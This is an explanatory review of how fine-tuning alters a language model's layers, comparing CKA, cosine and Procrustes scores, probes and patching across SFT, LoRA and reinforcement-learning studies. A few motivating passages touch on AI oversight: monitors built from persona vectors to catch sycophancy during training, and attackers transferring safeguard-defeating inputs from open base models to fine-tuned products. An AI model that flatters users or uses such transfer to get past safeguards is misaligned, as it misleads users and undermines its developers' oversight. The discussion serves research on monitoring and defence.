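# How fine-tuning changes a neural network's layers, and whether the middle layers stay stable enough to reuse

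## Layers, fine-tuning and the measures used to compare two models

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further on new data, usually a much smaller and more specialised set than the original. Most language models in everyday use have been fine-tuned at least once. A developer first trains a network to predict text from a very large corpus, then trains it on questions with good answers, and other people may train it again for medicine, law or customer service. The base model is the saved network from which a fine-tuning run starts, and the fine-tuned model is the saved network that the run produces. In many studies, the base model already follows instructions when the run starts.

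A network of this kind is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Fine-tuning can change all of them, but it tends to change some much more than others. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers between 20% and 80% of the way through the network as stable and the final ones as highly sensitive. If the middle layers stayed the same in every respect that matters, tools, defences and attacks developed on a base model would also work on every model fine-tuned from it. But "stable" can mean several things, and a layer may be stable by one measure but not by another.

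### How a transformer processes a token

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Call this vector $h_0$. Each layer then computes an update from the current vector and adds it:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, and $f_l$ stands for everything the layer does. An attention step brings in information from the vectors of other tokens (the notation omits this) and adds its result to the current token's vector. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately and adds its result too. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

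Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer removes it. A layer's activation, also called its "hidden state" or "representation", is the vector it outputs for one token. Because models differ in depth, researchers often give a layer's position as relative depth, so layer 16 of 32 is at 0.5.

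Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the same process as a sum. The vector at any point equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added:

$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k<l} f_k(h_k)$$

This form is handy for fine-tuning. Mark the fine-tuned model with a star and suppose that training left the starting vectors alone. The difference between the two models at layer $l$ is then

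$$h^*_l - h_l = \sum_{k<l} \left[ f^*_k(h^*_k) - f_k(h_k) \right]$$

A term in this sum can be nonzero because training changed the weights of layer $k$. It can also be nonzero when those weights are unchanged, because the layer now receives a different input. Freezing a layer, which means keeping its weights fixed during training, therefore does not prevent its activations from changing.

After fine-tuning, only the layers below the lowest trained weight are certain to give the same activations as before for the same input. For example, training only the last two layers of a 24-layer model leaves the activations of the first 22 unchanged. Activations above the lowest trained weight may hardly change, but this has to be measured. The inputs also have to match token for token, and chat models often receive the user's text wrapped in extra formatting that the base model never gets. If fine-tuning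 also trains the token embeddings, no layer is certain to give identical activations.

### What full fine-tuning, SFT and LoRA alter

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a matter of the data and the goal of training. The developer supplies example inputs $x$ with desired outputs $y$, and training raises the probability the model gives to each token of the desired output, given the input and the tokens before it:

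$$\max \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Zhao and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that as few as 1,000 carefully chosen examples can turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. The main alternative to training on examples is reinforcement learning, which trains the model using scores of its own outputs.

Which weights may move is a separate choice. Full fine-tuning lets all of them move. For a model with 175 billion weights, each fine-tuned version is then another 175 billion numbers to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. It keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

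$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the base model. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together hold 49,152 at rank 2. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was sufficient in GPT-3. In that model, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and in one configuration it cut the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

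LoRA keeps the original weights $W_0$, but a layer with a LoRA addition computes with $W_0 + BA$, so its activations differ from the base model's once $BA$ is no longer zero. The effect depends on which layers have an addition. Hu and colleagues used additions only in the attention matrices. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's account of its own training experiments, reports far better results with additions in all layers, especially in the MLPs. Fine-tuning this way trains weights from the first layer up, so any layer's activations may change.

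LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same performance while changing the model in different ways. Thinking Machines found that they performed equally well on small and medium instruction-tuning datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. Yet *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA adds "intruder dimensions" to the weight matrices, which are strong new directions unlike any in the original matrix. These did not appear in fully fine-tuned models or in one LoRA run with the very high rank of 2,048. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also cites evidence that LoRA shifts the model's probabilities for individual tokens less than full fine-tuning does. A finding that layers stay stable under LoRA may therefore not hold for full fine-tuning.

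### Why anyone wants stable middle layers

The most obvious reason to study which layers change is to save computing resources. If the lower half of a network needs no training, the computer can skip the backward pass through that half, and several fine-tuned models can share it. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) lists practices based on this idea: freezing lower layers, placing LoRA additions late in the network, and setting different learning rates at different depths. All of these assume that some layers predictably change more than others. The same kind of evidence can also support other advice. Zhao and colleagues take the stability of the middle layers as a reason to train only those layers.

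Another use is model merging, in which a developer combines the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base, for instance by averaging, to try to get one model with all their skills. This is more likely to work where the models still use the same directions in the residual stream for the same content.

Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, directions among a model's activations that correspond to a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Changes in a model's character during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along these directions, so a developer can use them to monitor for an unwanted trait during training. But the direction has to keep corresponding to sycophancy as the model changes. A company that runs dozens of fine-tuned versions of one base model would much prefer to build such a monitor once rather than once per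 version.

Stability would also help attackers. Anyone can download an openly released base model, search it for inputs that defeat its safeguards, and try those inputs on a product built from it. The more of the base model's internal processing fine-tuning leaves unchanged, the more likely those inputs are to work. Defenders want to predict which weaknesses a fine-tuned model has inherited before anyone exploits them.

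### Three ways to score similarity

To compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, researchers usually run both on the same $n$ inputs and collect one vector per input at a given layer. Zhao and colleagues compute each vector by averaging over the input's tokens, as does Billa. The vectors form a table $X$ for the base model and a table $Y$ for the fine-tuned model, each with $n$ rows and one column per entry of the residual stream.

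Cosine similarity compares each input's vector in one model with the same input's vector in the other:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The study averages this value over inputs. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. Because it is computed separately for each input, it also does not measure how the inputs lie relative to one another.

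Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, looks at nothing except how the inputs lie relative to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. After subtracting each column's mean from $X$ and $Y$, one computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

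where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula is less opaque than it looks. For each model, write down the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives an $n \times n$ table of how alike the model makes them. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, and runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all the activations, multiplying them all by the same number or adding the same vector to each leaves it unchanged.

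CKA responds to stretching along some directions and not others. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, even though a later layer could undo such a stretch. They proved that any score unchanged by all invertible linear maps becomes useless once a layer has at least as many entries as there are inputs, because every full-rank table then gets the same result. Comparisons of language models easily meet this condition. Billa uses 290 inputs, and even a small model's residual stream has several hundred entries.

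Procrustes distance takes yet another route. It rotates one table until it fits the other as well as possible and reports the mismatch that is left. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give it as

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q} \|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

where $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections and $\|\cdot\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values (roughly, its strengths along its main directions). In this form a change of scale counts as a difference. Billa first centres both tables and scales each to a Frobenius norm of 1, which removes shifts and overall scale from the comparison. The distance then runs from 0, identical up to rotation, to $\sqrt{2}$, essentially uncorrelated.

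| Change made to all of one model's activations | Cosine similarity | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | Procrustes distance after centring and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rotation | changes | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Same positive scale factor | no effect | no effect | changes | no effect |
| Same vector added | changes | no effect | changes | no effect |

Suppose a layer has two entries, and its activations for three inputs in the base model are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose also that fine-tuning rotates each activation vector by 90 degrees, giving (0, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Each new vector is at right angles to its old one, so the dot product is 0 for every input (for the first, 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0), and the average cosine similarity between old and new vectors drops from 1 to 0.

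For CKA, the columns already have mean zero, and multiplying out gives

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared entries of each matrix add up to 40, so CKA = 40 / (√40 × √40) = 1. Procrustes distance is 0 because rotating the points back by 90 degrees aligns them exactly. With a 60-degree rotation, cosine similarity would be 0.5 and the other two scores would not change.

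Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a transformer's whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect two networks trained from different random starts to share coordinates, and comparing them by raw cosine similarity would make little sense. A fine-tuned model starts in its base model's coordinates, so cosine similarity is a reasonable measure here and a drop in it deserves attention. None of these scores is conclusive by itself, since a high value can hide changes that matter for behaviour.

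### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching

Similarity scores describe a whole layer. Researchers also have tools for particular pieces of information inside it, and in practice they often aim to reuse those tools.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a layer's activation and predicts a property, such as whether a sentence is true or a request is harmful. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes, which multiply each entry of the activation by a learned weight and add up the results. Training a probe does not change the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the objections to the method. One is that its evidence is correlational. A successful probe shows that the information is available at that layer, but the model may not use it.

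A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h} = b + Dz$, where each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training objective, which adds a penalty $\Omega$ for using many features to the error of the reconstruction:

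$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \, \Omega(z)$$

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from a single layer while the model's weights stay frozen. The resulting dictionary of features is therefore specific to that layer and model. If the model is later fine-tuned, the old SAE may reconstruct the activations poorly. It may also reconstruct them well even though a feature that used to respond to one topic now responds to another.

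In activation patching, a researcher intervenes in a model's computation by overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from another, then observes the effect on the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again but, at one layer and one token position, inserts the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference. To study fine-tuning, the researcher can keep the prompt the same and insert an activation from the other model.

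Patching can give the wrong idea of how a model normally reaches its answer, even when it changes that answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which a patch did so by activating a dormant pathway. A related tool, the steering direction, is a vector that researchers add to or remove from activations to change behaviour, such as making a model refuse more or fewer requests.

### Unchanged in geometry, in readout or in function

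These methods test different senses in which a layer can be unchanged. A layer is unchanged in geometry if its activations keep their arrangement, which CKA and Procrustes distance measure. It is unchanged in readout if a probe trained on the base model still gives correct answers on the fine-tuned one. It is unchanged in function if swapping it with its counterpart in the other model, or swapping their activations, doesn't change what the model does.

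The two-dimensional example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a probe built on the base model flags any activation whose first entry exceeds 0.5. In the base model, it flags only the first input, whose first entry is 2. The rotation preserves the geometry but changes the first entries to 0, −1 and 1, so the same probe misses the first input and wrongly flags the third. If the later layers have rotated to match, the fine-tuned model still gives the same answers as the base model, but inserting the base model's activation at this layer would give the later layers a vector with the wrong orientation.

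A layer can also change substantially without affecting a probe or the model's behaviour. A linear probe depends on a single direction, so fine-tuning can rearrange everything orthogonal to that direction without reducing the probe's accuracy. Fine-tuning can also add a large component that no later layer uses, which lowers CKA but leaves behaviour unchanged. Because these measures can disagree, when one study reports that the middle layers are nearly identical and another reports that monitors fail on them, both may be right.

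According to Klabunde and colleagues, the one mostly safe inference is that if two models give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final output step explains the whole difference. Matching outputs don't imply matching activations, because models can compute the same outputs in different ways. Agreement also depends on the inputs chosen, since two models may give the same answers to easy questions but different answers to unusual ones.

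Some studies are more informative than their size suggests because they run more than one test on the same networks. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) used CKA to compare the layers of fine-tuned language models with each other and with those of the original models. In two model families, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the later layers of a fine-tuned model were very similar to each other. This suggested that they added little, so the researchers fed an earlier layer's activation straight to the part of the model that produces the answer. Performance barely dropped on many tasks. In a third family, ELECTRA, the later layers mostly had low CKA scores with one another, and the same shortcut reduced performance substantially.

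## Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

In most published layer-by-layer comparisons of a base model with its supervised fine-tuned version, the two models match closely in the early layers and differ most near the output. The size of the difference varies widely, with CKA similarity at the last layer about 0.94 in one study and 0.15 in another. There are fewer results for reinforcement learning, and they agree less.

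### Early work on image networks and BERT

Before transformers existed, researchers already expected early layers to be reusable. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly split the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the other half of the classes. Copying the first two layers had almost no effect on accuracy, copying the first three lowered it slightly, and copying more lowered it further.

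A control experiment showed that specialisation was only part of the reason. The researchers froze a network's lower layers and retrained the rest from scratch on the original data, so the classes stayed the same. Accuracy still fell when the network was split in the middle, most of all at layers 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers had learned to work together, and the new upper layers could not relearn this coordination. This explained most of the loss in accuracy at layers 3 to 5, while at layers 6 and 7 the main cause was features too specific to the old classes. Reusing a middle layer can therefore reduce accuracy even on its original task. However, the experiment did not compare a layer's activations before and after further training.

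In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared BERT, a 12-layer language model, with versions of it each fine-tuned on one of three tasks: MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which). Within each model, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 5,000 tokens, then correlated the original model's similarities with those of each fine-tuned version. CKA uses much the same idea. On Wikipedia text, the MNLI and SQuAD versions differed from BERT mainly in the top layers, but the parsing version began to diverge around layer 5.

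Fine-tuning on parsing changed BERT more deeply than fine-tuning on either of the other two tasks. This is surprising because BERT had seemed best prepared for parsing, and earlier work had suggested that it already held much of the information the task needs. The amount of relevant information a model already holds therefore seems to be a poor guide to how many layers fine-tuning will change.

Merchant and colleagues also trained probes on each model for eight kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and which words refer to the same thing. No probe's score fell by as much as three points after fine-tuning, whereas probing only the word embeddings, without context, lowered scores by 6 to 24 points. The fine-tuned models were tested with newly trained probes, so the scores show that the information was still there, but a probe trained on the original BERT might not have found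 it. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) used a different method in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* and reached a compatible conclusion, that fine-tuning pushed examples with different labels further apart but largely preserved the original spatial arrangement.

Phang and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve tasks and three newer models (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA), using only the activation of the special token from which each model makes its classification. In ALBERT, fine-tuned on a small inference task, roughly the first 10 of 24 layers resembled one another and the layers of the original model. The last 14 formed a second block of similar layers, unlike any in the original. A second run with a different random seed produced similar late layers. Nearly every fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT model showed the same split into two blocks. ELECTRA did not, perhaps because it was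 originally trained to detect replaced words, while the others were trained to fill in missing ones.

ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so fine-tuning changes every layer's weights identically. Its activations still stayed close to the original model's in the early layers but not in the late ones. A large change in a layer's activations therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning changed that layer's weights more than others.

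### Supervised fine-tuning in larger models

To study supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on its own, Zhao and colleagues needed pairs of models that differed only by SFT. They checked the main openly released families, including LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, but most either had no version trained with SFT alone or had mixed SFT with later stages such as preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. They chose Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo2, from 1 to 32 billion weights. For CKA, they used 1,000 texts from each of several datasets, including general knowledge, mathematics, encyclopaedia text and code.

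In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stays above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then falls suddenly to about 0.94 at the last layer, which is still high. Since CKA is the cosine of an angle, the two models' tables of similarities are no more than about 11 degrees apart for most of the network and about 20 degrees apart at the end.

These numbers don't quite match the stable region of 20% to 80% given in the paper's summary. By CKA, the model is stable from the first layer to about 88% of the way through, and the first fifth is no less stable than the middle. The lower limit of 20% comes from the researchers' tests of which layers are most worth training. Based on the similarity scores alone, someone hoping to reuse a layer could take it from anywhere except the end of the network, with no particular reason to prefer the middle.

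Zhao and colleagues also measured the mean shift, which is the distance between the average activation in the base model, $\mu_b$, and in the fine-tuned model, $\mu_s$:

$$\|\mu_s - \mu_b\|_2$$

CKA subtracts these averages before comparing activations, so it would miss such a shift. In a 40-layer model, the shift stays below 1.0 for the first 35 layers and exceeds 12 by the end. Some of that increase comes from the scale of the activations, which grow much larger in roughly the last fifth of both the base and fine-tuned models. But cosine similarity also falls near the output, so fine-tuning also changes their direction there.

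The same late layers turn the model's internal state into a choice of next token. When the researchers tried to predict the next token directly from each layer of the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers, then rose above 60% on one dataset within the last 14. Fine-tuning may therefore have mostly changed how the model words its answers, though finding both effects in the same layers doesn't prove it.

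To see whether weights follow the same pattern, the researchers ran further fine-tuning of their own on a separate dataset. For each layer they added up the change in its four attention matrices:

$$\Delta W^{(l)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W \in \{W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O\}} \|W_s^{(l)} - W_b^{(l)}\|_F^2}$$

In the 13-billion-parameter model, this measure was about 0.05 in the early layers and more than 0.10 in the last. It correlated with cosine similarity across layers at −0.79, so layers whose weights changed more also tended to have activations that differed more. But any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate, and the measure leaves out the MLPs, which hold most of a typical transformer's weights.

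In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) covered more tasks with smaller models. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for judging sentiment, answering questions and translating English into French. They compared individual tokens rather than averaging over each text. For every model and dataset, CKA showed the largest change in roughly the last tenth of the network. The paper describes the change as "in the order of 0.7 to 0.9" but doesn't make clear whether that is the CKA score or the drop from 1, so the size of the change is less certain than its location.

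Li and colleagues also measured attention patterns, meaning how much weight each attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) gives to each earlier token. For each head, they compared how token $i$ of text $k$ distributed its attention before fine-tuning, $p_{k,i}$, with how it did so afterwards, $q_{k,i}$. They then averaged over the tokens of each text and over all texts:

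$$\text{change in a head} = \underset{\text{texts } k}{\text{mean}} \;\; \underset{\text{tokens } i}{\text{mean}} \;\; \mathrm{KL}(p_{k,i} \,\|\, q_{k,i})$$

The KL divergence is zero when a token distributes its attention exactly as before and grows as the two distributions differ more. Unlike CKA, it showed no common pattern across layers, and which layers changed most depended on the model and the task. So even within one study of one set of models, which layers change depends on whether one compares the vectors or the attention that helps produce them.

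The average divergence was roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. The researchers suggest that larger models need smaller changes because they already have richer features. That may be right, but the two models also come from different generations, and their training runs used different batch sizes and made different numbers of passes through the data.

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train a small instruction-following model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on bad medical advice. On 150 medical prompts, CKA stayed high in the early layers and dropped in the last three, with the lowest score at the third from last. The layer-by-layer profiles correlated at 0.99 when the researchers reworded the prompts and, separately, when they repeated the training with three random seeds. So for one base model and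 one dataset, the location of the change can be quite predictable.

### Larger changes in translation and in small models

A final CKA of 0.94 is unusually high. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small transformers with 2 to 8 layers from scratch, then fully fine-tuned them to answer questions about who did what to whom in a sentence. The early layers stayed stable, but CKA in the deeper layers fell to between 0.25 and 0.49.

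These models had far more to learn than OLMo2 did when it became a chat model. They had seen only about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and had never marked the start and end of an answer, as the new task required. The largest one scored 65.8 out of 100 when the researchers fine-tuned all its weights, but 44.7 when they froze the transformer layers and trained only the word embeddings and a simple output step. Much of the skill came from fine-tuning, and the activations changed accordingly. Because these models have so few layers, their "deeper" layers can include the middle of the network.

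Fine-tuning for translation is the clearest case of a large change in a model of ordinary size. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fully fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a 36-layer model that already followed instructions. They trained each copy to translate in one direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, using 5 to 10 million sentence pairs. They then computed CKA separately for the source text (the model's input) and the target text (its output).

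| Fine-tuned to translate | Target text, layer 34 | Target text, layer 35 | Target text, layer 36 | Source text, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| English to Bengali | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| English to Tamil | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| English to Telugu | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Hindi to English | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Bengali to English | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
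| Tamil to English | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Telugu to English | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

When the output is in one of the Indian languages, nearly all the target-side change happens in the last layer. The scores are lowest for Tamil and Telugu, the base model's two weakest target languages. When the output is English, which the base model already wrote well, the last layer changes much less. A score averaged over the whole sequence would have made this difference harder to see.

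Earlier layers stay closer to the base model. The paper gives average CKA scores of 0.985 to 0.992 for layers 0 to 11 and 0.92 to 0.96 for layers 12 to 27. Its averages for layers 28 to 36 are between 0.64 and 0.74, which is hard to reconcile with target-side scores of around 0.9 at layers 34 and 35, so the layer-by-layer figures are a safer guide to the end of the network. After fine-tuning on millions of translation pairs, the middle layers were similar but not nearly identical to the base model's, and they had changed more than almost all of OLMo2's 64 layers did.

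Gain and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with each other. Given English source text, the four models that translate out of English score above 0.95 against one another at layer 36 but only about 0.6 against the base, so four separate runs moved the English activations away from the base in much the same way. On the target side, the scores between these models drop to between 0.10 and 0.25, which indicates that their outputs are arranged differently. Even there, mostly the same MLP neurons were active equally often in all four models, with cosine similarities typically above 0.98 in the middle and upper layers.

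This affected how well the models merged. The separate models that translate out of English scored between 12.6 and 29.2 on their own languages in BLEU, a measure of translation quality out of 100, while the best merged version averaged 3.6 across the four languages. Merging worked better for the models that translate into English: the best merged version averaged 22.1, against 28.0 to 37.8 for the separate models.

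### Reinforcement learning and preference training

Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out the training stages that usually follow SFT, and far fewer studies have compared activations across those stages than across SFT. This gap is serious because they surveyed released models and found that most instruction-following ones had gone through at least one of those stages. The few available results come from different models, measures and inputs, and they conflict on where the change occurs.

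Two papers suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares models trained with each method to similar accuracy on a new task. Using a variant of CKA that considers only each input's nearest neighbours, it found that similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. These scores measure how much each method changed the model overall, not which layers changed.

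*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared individual layers before and after reinforcement learning. The models had already gone through "mid-training", an extra stage on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text. Reinforcement learning changed only about 5% of the weights, while mid-training had changed more than 90%. CKA between the models before and after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998 at every layer, for three models and three sets of inputs. This CKA result is the strongest evidence for stable geometry in any of these studies, and it applies to the last layers as well as the middle ones.

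The other studies of reinforcement learning found more movement. All three used GRPO, a method in which the model produces several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that CKA fell smoothly with depth after a model learned to reason with tools. MLP outputs changed slightly more than attention outputs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also found, using sparse autoencoder features, that change grew with depth.

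*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B changed most, around layer 12 of 28, while the early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. The study measured how clearly the activations separated the turns of a game, using an F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. At layer 12, this fell from 5,285 to 316 during training, but at layer 18 of the trained model it was 5,379. The network still contained the information, but a probe at layer 12 would have had a much weaker signal to detect.

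This result doesn't strictly contradict the CKA score of 0.998 that Runwal and colleagues reported. An F statistic measures one kind of information in the activations, while CKA compares their whole arrangement, so the F statistic can collapse while CKA barely changes. The models and tasks also differed. Still, the result means we can't assume that the middle layers are the safe ones to reuse after reinforcement learning.

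The evidence for preference training is only indirect. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares models trained from the same base by different methods, but doesn't compare them with the base. One of the methods is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On 100 school mathematics problems, the CKA between a DPO model and one trained another way fell to about 0.45 in the final third of Qwen3-4B and about 0.62 in Llama-3.2-3B. The CKA between a model trained by SFT and one trained by a close variant of SFT stayed above 0.99 throughout.

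Some information about the base can still be recovered from this. If the similarity tables of two models are a certain angle apart, at least one of them must be half that angle or more from the table of their common base. This gives a limit:

$$\min(\mathrm{CKA}_1, \mathrm{CKA}_2) \le \sqrt{\frac{1 + \mathrm{CKA}_{12}}{2}}$$

where $\mathrm{CKA}_1$ and $\mathrm{CKA}_2$ compare each model with the base and $\mathrm{CKA}_{12}$ compares them with each other. With a score of 0.45, at least one of the two Qwen3-4B models has a CKA with the base of 0.85 or lower at that depth. For Llama-3.2-3B the limit is 0.90. The DPO model is the likelier one, since it was the outlier among the methods, but the comparison can't settle that.

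| Study | Base model and training | Measure | Inputs | Where activations changed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant and colleagues | BERT; three separate tasks | Correlation of similarity tables | 5,000 tokens | Top layers; from about layer 5 of 12 for parsing |
| Phang and colleagues | RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA; twelve tasks | CKA | Each task's validation examples, one token each | Later block of layers; no clear split in ELECTRA |
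| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo2 1B to 32B, Mistral-7B; SFT | CKA, cosine similarity, mean shift | 1,000 texts per dataset for CKA | After layer 56 of 64 in the 32B model |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B; full fine-tuning | CKA | Texts from six datasets, token by token | Last tenth of the network |
| Ciaperoni and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned; LoRA | CKA | 150 medical prompts | Last three layers |
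| Griffiths and Musolesi | Four small transformers; full fine-tuning | CKA | Questions about sentences | Deeper layers |
| Gain and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct; full fine-tuning for translation | CKA | Source and target text separately | Layer 36 of 36 |
| Runwal and colleagues | Three mid-trained models; reinforcement learning | CKA | Three sets of texts | Almost no change at any layer |
| *The Reasoning Trap* | A language model learning tool use; GRPO | CKA | Tool-use prompts | Gradual increase with depth |
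| *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* | Qwen2.5-1.5B; GRPO | F statistic for turns of a game | Game prompts | Around layer 12 of 28 |
| *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* | Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned; DPO and other methods | CKA between trained models | 100 mathematics problems | Final third |

### Limits of before-and-after comparisons

A similarity profile shows where two models differ, but not where the difference began. A change made at layer 20 can still be present in the residual stream at layer 60, and later layers may enlarge it. The profile also doesn't show which part of the training caused the difference. Ciaperoni and colleagues call CKA evidence of location, not of cause. As a control, they trained another copy of their model on correct medical advice. Training on bad advice made the model significantly less likely to recommend urgent care,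 while training on correct advice had no significant effect. A CKA comparison of only the base and harmful models could not separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of training on medical answers in general, so the drop in similarity in the last three layers might reflect either.

The layers that change in one training run may also not be the ones that had to change. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2026) trained randomly chosen "slices" of a model's weight matrices, each a few neighbouring rows or columns, and froze everything else. A single row or column per matrix was often enough to match full fine-tuning. Their explanation is that a trained model's activations already contain most of what a new task needs, and that training different slices of a matrix makes use of it about equally well. The slice width needed depends on the task. A very narrow slice is enough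 when a few directions carry most of the variation in the activations. If training many different sets of weights can produce the same improvement, the pattern of change across layers in one run partly reflects which weights the developer trained.

High similarity also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Runwal and colleagues report that reinforcement learning left CKA above 0.998 in the models they measured, yet it gradually enabled a mid-trained Granite model to solve problems it previously couldn't. Conversely, Li and colleagues found that the layers that changed most were often not those that contributed most to the task.

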